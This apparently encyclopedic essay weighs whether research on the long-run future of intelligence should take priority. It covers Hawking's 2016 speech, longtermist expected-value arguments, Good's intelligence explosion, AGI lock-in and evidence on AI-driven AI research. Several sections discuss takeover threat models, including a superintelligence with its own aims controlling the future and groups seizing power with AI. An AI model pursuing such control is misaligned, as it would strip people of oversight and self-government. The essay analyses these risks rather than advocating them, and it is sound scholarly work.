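# Should the long-run future of intelligence be studied ahead of past and present problems? The argument and the evidence

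## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The long-run future of intelligence is how human and machine intelligence will develop over centuries or longer, and how that will affect civilisation. Some philosophers and scientists think studying it should take priority over research on past and present problems. They argue that the development of intelligence, especially machine intelligence, will determine how civilisation fares for a very long time. Critics would prioritise the problems people already have, including the harm AI systems are causing now. Others say nobody has to choose, because the two kinds of work overlap.

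The physicist Stephen Hawking stated the argument briefly on 19 October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He said that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was "a welcome change that people are studying instead the future of intelligence".

### The speech and the Centre

The whole speech is about 400 words long in the transcript that accompanies the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. After the remark on history, Hawking said that everything civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence, from mastering fire and growing food to understanding the cosmos. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so he thought computers could, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it. He hoped that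 people whose minds AI had amplified might undo some of the damage that industrialisation did to nature, and that they would aim to end disease and poverty. He warned of powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great disruption to the economy and, later, an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours.

Hawking was giving a welcome at a launch, so it would be unfair to read his remarks as a worked-out argument. He compared the Centre's work only with history, and as a joke. The joke also fits poorly with his next point, that human intelligence produced everything civilisation has achieved. If it did, it presumably produced the stupidity he joked about as well, so more intelligence does not by itself ensure a better future. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) had already made the underlying point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*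 that intelligence may be necessary for a good long-run future but is not sufficient.

Most of the dangers Hawking described were also fairly near-term. In the speech, he referred to a call for research that he and a few others had made in 2014. That year he wrote a newspaper article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They sorted similar dangers by date, with autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and machines that repeatedly improve their own design after that. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

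The Centre's remit also combined short-term and long-term questions from the start. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million over ten years. The proposal came from two existing Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley joined as partners. In its announcement, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER promised work on opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". The academic director, the philosopher Huw Price, described the goal there as making the best of AI as it develops over the coming decades. That is a much shorter period than the centuries or more on which the philosophical argument depends.

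The first three-year phase of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had seven projects. One, described in the Centre's *AI trust & transparency*, started from the premise that organisations were already deploying AI systems widely and needed to know when those systems would fail. Another, on regulating autonomous weapons, aimed to connect people working on military AI with experts in international law and the history of arms control. So the Centre, which Hawking praised for studying the future "instead" of history, planned to use history from the beginning. It still covers a wide range of topics. *Our Research*, a survey by the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge institute to which the Centre now belongs, includes among them discrimination that AI amplifies, automated warfare and consciousness.

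### The argument in five steps

Hawking supplied pieces of an argument. A reconstruction that fills in the missing parts looks like this:

1. The future may be far larger than the present, and the people in it count.
2. The course that intelligence takes will strongly shape that future.
3. Study done now can change that course, and the change can last.
4. The next unit of effort, such as a researcher's year or a pound, does more good here than elsewhere.
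5. So researchers, funders and citizens should shift effort towards the long-run future of intelligence.

The speech includes a version of step 2. It also includes step 3, but only as an unsupported claim in the closing line that the Centre's research is crucial to the species. It does not cover the size of the future or how the Centre's work compares with other uses of the money.

**Step 1** combines an estimate of how many people could live in the future with a moral claim about how much their lives matter. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or roughly 10^16 lives of normal length, on Earth alone. This number affects today's priorities only if those future lives matter morally now. Bostrom explicitly assumes, as a simplification, that the value of a life does not depend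 on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, usually starts from a similar assumption, which many philosophers reject.

**Step 2** is a causal claim. Its advocates mostly have in mind superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, intelligence is what allowed humans to build a civilisation and dominate the planet, so the arrival of much smarter agents would arguably be the most significant event in human history. This is an analogy from one species to machines, and it gives weaker support than Hawking's phrase "it therefore follows" suggests. Hawking himself deduced only that such machines are possible in theory.

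**Step 3** can fail because study might change nothing, or because later events might soon undo what it changes. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper on research priorities by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, quotes a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about the first kind of failure. Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could work productively on such a problem before setting foot on the planet. His remark doesn't challenge steps 1 and 2, because a problem can be enormous even if nothing useful can be done about it this year.

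The second failure concerns persistence, which is how long the effect of an action lasts before other events cancel it. A technical standard for AI systems might be obsolete in ten years. Human extinction, by contrast, is permanent, which is why so much of the literature on the long-run future concentrates on existential risk. This is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could have been. Bostrom lists four ways it could happen. Humanity could die out, survive but never reach an advanced level of technology, reach that level in a form that is bad and can't be fixed, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects. The exact definition of existential risk is still unsettled. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions, some in terms of lost potential and some in terms of lost expected value.

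People normally use expected value for the comparison in **step 4** as well. They calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. One will certainly save 50 lives. The other has a one in a hundred chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The risky project has an expected value of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives, twice that of the safe one, even though it will most likely save nobody. If the chance is one in a thousand instead, its expected value falls to 10 lives, a fifth of the safe project's.

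The result therefore depends on the probability that a year of research will avert a catastrophe, and there is no established figure for that. Bostrom concedes that much of the risk lies in speculative scenarios whose probabilities can't be estimated precisely by any rigorous method. He adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. That seems right, but a funder still can't tell from it whether the research has a one in a hundred chance of averting a catastrophe or one in a hundred billion.

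People who compare causes often break step 4 into three factors: importance (the size of the problem), tractability (how much difference effort makes), and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets). Keeping these apart prevents some wasted arguments, such as one that Prunkl and Whittlestone describe. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never assumed it was imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today, which a survey about dates does little to settle.

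The "elsewhere" in step 4 ranges from medieval history to malaria. Within AI research the rivalry is narrower, between AI safety, a research community centred on controlling highly capable systems, and AI ethics, one centred on harms to people and groups from systems in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the distraction hypothesis, the charge by many in AI ethics that the safety community's focus on unlikely but enormous risks draws talent, money and attention away from harms that are already happening and that fall hardest on marginalised groups. If the hypothesis is true, work on the long-run future has a downside that the simple sum above leaves out. Roytburg and Miller also record a complaint about tractability from the safety side, that calls for justice or inclusivity can be hard to turn into anything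 an engineer can build.

Neither community fits the argument exactly. Some safety researchers work on the security of systems in use today, and the long-run future of intelligence involves questions about human minds and political institutions that have little to do with controlling a machine.

**Step 5** adds the premise that people ought to put effort wherever it does the most expected good. A foundation can more or less do that, but a historian of the Tudor court cannot become a useful AI researcher just by deciding to, and a citizen may have duties to neighbours that no expected benefit in the year 3000 overrides. In the Independent article, Hawking and his co-authors asked only that "all of us" consider what we can do now to improve the chances of a good outcome.

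### Three readings of the conclusion

"Shift effort" could mean moving a few people or moving everyone, and the steps carry very different loads depending on which it is.

Taken literally, Hawking's "instead" gives the replacement claim, which is that people should study the future of intelligence and not past or present problems. This claim needs all five steps, and step 4 must hold for every unit of effort, including the last historian and the last pound spent on present-day harms. That is very hard to believe, because the first ten people to work on a neglected question can take its easiest parts, and the ten-thousandth will struggle to find anything comparable. The replacement claim also fails if studying the future requires studying the past and present, as the Centre's own weapons project suggests it does.

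Another problem is that someone would have to sort research into near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that these labels conflate at least four separate matters: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Research can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, injustice that today's algorithms perpetuate might have irreversible consequences for inequality, in which case a study of a system now in use is also a study of the long-run future. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research on the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists or soon will, largely because they thought others had neglected them. Another Cambridge paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, goes further and calls the supposed disconnect between the two a mistake.

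The minimum claim, at the other end, is that some researchers and some money should go to the future of intelligence. It requires a reasonable chance that steps 2 and 3 are true, plus a weak form of step 4, that the first few researchers on the subject do more good than they would in a crowded field. It does not require step 1. If machines might overtake human intelligence within this century, people alive today and their children have enough at stake to justify a research centre, even to someone who gives no weight to the year 3000. The minimum claim therefore does little to settle whether this research should come ahead of work on past and present problems, since anyone content with the Leverhulme grant has already accepted it.

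The marginal claim, that the next researcher or pound would do the most good if devoted to the future of intelligence, lies between these and is the reading most worth testing. It requires step 4 to hold as written, at the current level of effort, and against the best alternative rather than just the average one. In most versions the claim depends heavily on step 1, because the vast number of future lives makes up for a small chance of success. A person who rejects step 1 could still accept the marginal claim, but would need a much higher estimate of the danger to people now living, or of how far research can reduce it.

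The marginal claim can also be true in one year and false in another. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors wrote in the Independent that little serious research on these issues was going on outside non-profit institutes, and they named four. By 2025 AI safety was one of two sizeable research communities that Roytburg and Miller mapped across twelve major conferences. That growth lowers the problem's neglectedness score without changing its importance, so a funder persuaded by the marginal claim in 2014 would have to reassess it using current numbers.

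## Arguments that intelligence will decide the long-run future

Step 2 of the argument is that how intelligence develops will strongly shape the long-run future. At least three separate arguments support this. I. J. Good argued that machines could improve very fast. Nick Bostrom argued that control goes to whoever is most intelligent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make an outcome last almost indefinitely. An objection to one argument often does not affect the other two.

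### A machine that designs better machines

Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Good described how this could happen. In an early version of his argument, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a much more expensive one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

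The famous version comes from his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

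Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Lines 1 to 3 are close to true by definition. Line 4 is the weak one, because every machine could design a better successor while the improvements keep shrinking. If the first redesign gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21% better than the original.

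Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what must be true for line 4 to hold. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can train a system to the same level with less computing power. Higher efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Adding the two effects gives a total elasticity, the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements from a 1% rise in efficiency.

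Whether growth accelerates depends on whether that number is above 1. If it is 0.5, doubling efficiency multiplies the flow of improvements by about 1.4, but the stock they add to has doubled, so the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, toward zero. If it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If it is 1.5, each doubling multiplies the flow by 2.8, so the growth rate rises by about 40% and keeps rising with no extra researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

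So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Whether line 4 holds is an empirical matter, and since 2025 there has been some evidence on it.

### Gorillas and permanent institutions

In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares humanity's possible future with the present situation of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but a fairly modest difference between the two kinds of brain has made their fate depend more on people than on themselves. Bostrom reasons that if machines come to exceed human intelligence in general, our fate will depend on them in the same way. The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or on machines being hostile. People destroy gorillas' habitat when they clear forest for farmland, even without hostility toward gorillas.

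Bostrom accepts the obvious difference that people can design the first machines, whereas gorillas did not design humans. The comparison is therefore a reason to design the machines carefully, rather than a prediction that they will defeat people. Researchers also disagree about what gave humans their power over other species.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make lock-in possible. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. They argue that human institutions drift because founders die, their successors want different things, and written constitutions need interpreters, who disagree about cases the founders never imagined. AGI could remove each of these causes. An institution could store a detailed specification of its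 values digitally, with many copies and error correction to prevent degradation. It could also store whole minds that understand those values, and consult an unaltered copy when a new case comes up. AI systems could do the institution's work, check one another for drift, and replace any that had changed.

That leaves threats from outside, such as a rebellion or a rival power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

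This is a claim about what would be technically feasible. It assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably hold the values given to them, and that some coalition both wants permanence and gets enough power to impose it. It gives no probability for either. But it bears on step 3 of the main argument as well as step 2, because it describes a way for a decision's effects to persist. It also doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses, since an institution set up after two centuries of slow progress could last just as long.

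### What can wait for more capable successors

If intelligence matters this much, perhaps work on most other problems should wait until there is more of it. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI laboratory DeepMind, used to describe its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

As a reason to put other problems second, the slogan assumes that a shortage of intelligence is what holds them up. That was largely true for protein structures, but it is much less true for malaria, since people have known for decades that bed nets work and many families still don't have them. The slogan also assumes that the first step will come soon enough for waiting to do little harm, and that the resulting system will do what people want, which is Good's condition about docility.

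In the closing chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a more careful version of the argument, which he calls "philosophy with a deadline". Someone who solves a deep problem in mathematics or philosophy usually just makes the answer available sooner, since someone else would have found it eventually. If far more capable minds exist within a few generations, they will find the answer anyway, so solving the problem now would give the world the answer only a few generations earlier. Bostrom suggests leaving many eternal questions to those successors and working now on whatever people must get right beforehand for there to be competent successors at all.

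This works well for questions where nobody suffers during the wait, but less well for disease. Suppose a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and ordinary research would find it in 40 years. Finding it today saves 400,000 people. If an AI system is certain to find it in 10 years, finding it today saves only 100,000. If there is an even chance that the AI system does so, and ordinary research would otherwise still take 40 years, the expected number is 250,000. Confidence in AI lowers the value of present medical research, by three quarters in the certain case, but never to zero, because people would die in the meantime.

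In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) challenge a more extreme form of the view, which they say is common among people who expect superintelligence. On that view, alignment is the only thing people need to get right today, meaning that AI systems must reliably pursue the aims people intend. The reasoning is that nothing else matters if alignment fails, and that aligned superintelligence will handle the remaining problems if it succeeds.

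MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as the manual search for drug candidates and preparation for nanotechnology. But some dangers will come too early to put off. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control a later superintelligence. Waiting would also mean missing some opportunities. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood for nearly 60 years.

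Other preparations take time. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need to learn enough to judge the advice they get. Some bargains are only possible while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one side has won, it has no reason to share.

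The case against leaving every problem to superintelligence seems strong, even if some of these examples fail. But it changes what the priority looks like in practice, because much of the work that cannot wait is work that someone worried only about the next ten years would also want done. Stopping small groups from seizing power, making company bosses accountable and writing rules for weapons are all familiar political problems.

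### Whether intelligence is one thing

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the whole discussion rests on a poor concept of intelligence. He says people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

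The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Pinker in a 2026 open letter. His argument relies only on the common-sense claim that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is more intelligent than its earlier model GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He supports this with a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on benchmarks as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. The research group Epoch AI combines such scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alexander also cites a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size can be measured in different ways, such as length and surface area.

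Alexander has the stronger argument on the first half of Pinker's objection. Words with fuzzy edges can still have clear cases, and the correlations are real. But they are correlations among language models, which companies build by broadly similar methods and score on tests that are easy to mark, so it would be a leap to infer that the same factor covers winning a war or running a ministry. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this gap in their model, where "narrow" capabilities useful for improving algorithms can accelerate while the "broad" ones that matter to the economy do not.

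The general factor also doesn't answer the second half, about observation and experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, but they concede that progress will be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work suggests a different objection, this one to the gorilla comparison, though he was not writing about machines. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture, the know-how that groups accumulate over generations and no individual could work out alone. He describes well-equipped European explorers, as clever as anyone, who starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for centuries. In tests he discusses, toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving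 space and quantity, and did far better only at learning from others. If he is right, even a brilliant machine might achieve little on its own.

But AI systems learn from an enormous stock of human writing, and a developer can copy whatever one system learns into thousands of others, which no human teacher can do with pupils. So Henrich's account may strengthen the comparison, because it suggests that the advantage goes to whoever learns from others fastest. It does weaken the idea of a lone genius machine. Much of an organisation's knowledge also lies in people's habits and was never written down, so AI systems would still face the explorers' problem there.

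### Bottlenecks, and AI in AI research

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes Good's line 4. He argues that worthwhile ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, and that a process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If AI eliminated three-quarters of the time research takes, and the remaining quarter was spent waiting for experiments, research would go four times as fast, and further increases in intelligence would not speed it up.

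Historical evidence supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries have made new ones harder to get, and steady growth has required ever more researchers. Experiments are an obvious candidate for the slow part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. If better AI researchers need proportionally more experiments, the supply of chips will limit their progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in this work, but their results were inconclusive.

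Supporters have a reply that does not rely on a feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the efficiency with which systems use it grows about tenfold. Together, these trends imply that once AI research effort matches human effort, it would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. Even with heavy diminishing returns, that would add a lot of research. The argument depends on the trends continuing until AI effort matches human effort. It also counts only thinking, and Thorstad's bottleneck objection is that thinking will not be the scarce part.

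Cunningham and colleagues have made the best attempt so far to check whether the feedback loop sustains itself. In recent years, AI research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled annually. They reason that for progress to continue without new people or chips, each tripling of efficiency would have to produce AI good enough to triple research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch index, so each point would need to raise research effort by about 15%.

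The observed gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025, when evidence that AI sped up engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

That result depends on uncertain inputs, and correcting them could move it either way. The calculation assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth, which counts every stage of development and not just initial training. Using tenfold growth in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But they think the fourfold productivity gain behind the 9% is very likely too high. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation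 that tests advanced AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. So "not yet" looks right unless the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and the highest estimate of productivity are both correct.

But it is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point has been rising, so it could understate how close the latest models are to the threshold. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that no proposed bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Watching the pace of progress won't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model in which AI development can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid without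 any self-amplification.

Most of the other evidence comes from the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company moved from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying snippets, to agents writing whole files. Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to a summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

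OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August.

These numbers show that researchers inside the companies use AI very heavily. They are weaker evidence about discovery, because eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many good ideas, and $600 a day measures spending rather than results. Anthropic has more direct evidence from comparing Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Its April 2026 model did better than the researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for the 2025 models, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

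The Decoder reports an outside test by METR that used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record, and they made only small contributions. The human contributors had already found the easy improvements by then, so the models faced a hard version of the task, but Thorstad's argument is about that version.

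### From capability to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI would transform the world quickly even if laboratories made very rapid progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that there is a limit to how fast each of these can happen, and that only the last has large effects on society.

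Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Safety concerns slow progress further where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a similar cycle of trying, collecting data and adjusting.

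Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That figure is old now, but more recent evidence points the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

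The essay's other main claim is that capability does not automatically bring power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and organisations decide what AI systems may do, and they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling these systems. They regard superintelligence, as usually described, as incoherent. The claim about power directly answers the gorilla comparison, but it is a prediction about what people will choose. A firm that keeps a person checking every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and armies may face similar pressure.

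Slow adoption is well supported for hospitals and factories, but AI research can speed up without them. The feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model runs through AI laboratories, which are among the quickest adopters anywhere. Slowness in the wider economy affects this loop mainly by limiting the laboratories' funding and permission to build. For example, local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

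More importantly, a delay of 40 years is small next to the centuries that step 2 covers. Electricity took decades to have much effect, but it eventually changed most of industry and daily life. Someone can accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion and still think that intelligence will decide the long-run future, only later.

Slow diffusion matters most to whether the long-run future of intelligence is worth studying now. If change takes decades, people will see much of it coming and can correct mistakes as they go, which weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for preparing early. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can foresee only so much. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

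## Moral arguments for giving weight to the distant future

In step 1 of the argument, Bostrom assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Most moral philosophers agree that timing doesn't affect a life's value. The claim that it is good to create happy people is far more controversial, so it matters how much of the argument depends on it.

### Whether the date matters

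*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a near-consensus among moral philosophers that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs. The supporters it lists include Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, and Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save if later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. Derek Parfit defended the same view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Economists are more divided, with 38% agreeing in a survey of specialists that the paper cites.

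Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, use an example to support giving weight to the distant future. Suppose you can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, and nothing else depends on your choice. They think it's clear that you should save the two. They accept that it makes sense to prefer a pound now to a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for a richer person. That reason doesn't apply to torture, because pain doesn't become milder as the world grows richer.

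Even a slight preference for the present would defeat the case for longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. If the population stays constant, the entire future, however long, then counts for only about as much as a hundred years at full weight. But at the same rate, someone in 1026 could have treated one death in their own village as worse than 20,000 deaths today, which is very hard to defend. The claim that a harm matters equally whenever it occurs therefore looks secure, though there are problems with the further conclusions longtermists draw from it.

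### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is, roughly, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Greaves and MacAskill limit their exact version to the most important decisions, such as how a society spends money that it could put to any use, or which career a graduate chooses. They claim that in those decisions:

1. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
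2. Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Here, "the far future" means the time from about 100 years after the decision onwards. "Good" describes the results someone could reasonably expect when making the choice, whatever happens afterwards.

Greaves and MacAskill argue for this using what they call the benefit ratio. It compares the most good anyone can expect to do in the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, with the most good anyone can expect to do in the near future. If the first is many times larger, claim 2 follows, and so does claim 1 once they set aside options that do net harm in the near future. Their near-future benchmark is bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. So they need only one way of spending $100 that does far more good than that for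 the far future.

How much good $100 can do depends on how many people will live in the far future. In a cautious example, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which gives 10^17 people. Multiplying by 0.1% gives an expected 10^14, or 100 trillion, people, more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

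The figure of 100 trillion people is an average and has little to do with what will probably happen. All of it comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the example assigns no value to the other 99.9% of possibilities. But humanity would also reach that number by lasting a million years at the same rate, a lifespan within the normal range for a mammal species.

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is 10^14. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for the chance that people settle other planets or that huge numbers of conscious digital minds exist.

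An action must also have lasting effects. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about constantly but stays put if it drops into a hole. They call a lasting condition of this kind a persistent state, and human extinction is the clearest example. Greaves and MacAskill add kinds of lock-in, in which a superintelligence with its own aims, or one that shares a dictator's ideology, controls a heavily populated future for a very long time. People today can therefore try to prevent extinction or to make a good persistent state more likely than a bad one.

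Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number of lives, or their equivalent in value, that each $100 would save:

| Use of $100 | If 10^14 future people | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
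| Making superintelligence safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If 10^14 people will live in the future, asteroid detection does much less good per dollar than bed nets, and pandemic preparation does slightly less. Only spending to prevent an AI catastrophe does more, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill judge that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective this work is.

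The asteroid figures also depend heavily on estimates of extinction risk, and those estimates disagree. In their chapter with Thornley, published the same year, Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. With 100 trillion future people, the cost is $400 per life. The table implies a cost of more than $3 million per life for the same number of people, because it uses a much lower risk of impact and assumes that most impacts would leave survivors.

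### Surviving and doing well

MacAskill now thinks longtermists concentrate too much on survival, as he argued in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays for the research organisation Forethought. A forum post, *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, reproduces his main calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

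The result depends on the assumption that survivors can expect only 10% of the best future's value. If they could expect 90%, making survival certain would add 18% of that value, and perfecting the future would add only 8%. In general, there is more to gain from raising whichever is lower, the chance of survival or the share of value survivors can expect. One of MacAskill's reasons for expecting a low share is that a future's value may be the product of several factors. If ten features of a society each reach 80% of their best level, the society achieves only about 11% of its potential value when the features multiply, compared with 80% when they add.

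MacAskill concedes that it is much less clear how to improve the future than how to protect it, and he regards this as the strongest argument against his proposal. The objection is serious because people disagree about what the best future would contain, and trying to lock in the wrong values could do lasting damage. Even so, the essays change what a longtermist would study, because if survival is only part of the problem, political institutions and moral disagreement deserve as much attention as asteroids.

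### Whether creating happy people is a benefit

The New York Review of Books recounts that, near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. City Journal reports that the philosopher Kieran Setiya has the opposite intuition and considers it natural to think that losing 99% of people is almost as bad as losing everyone.

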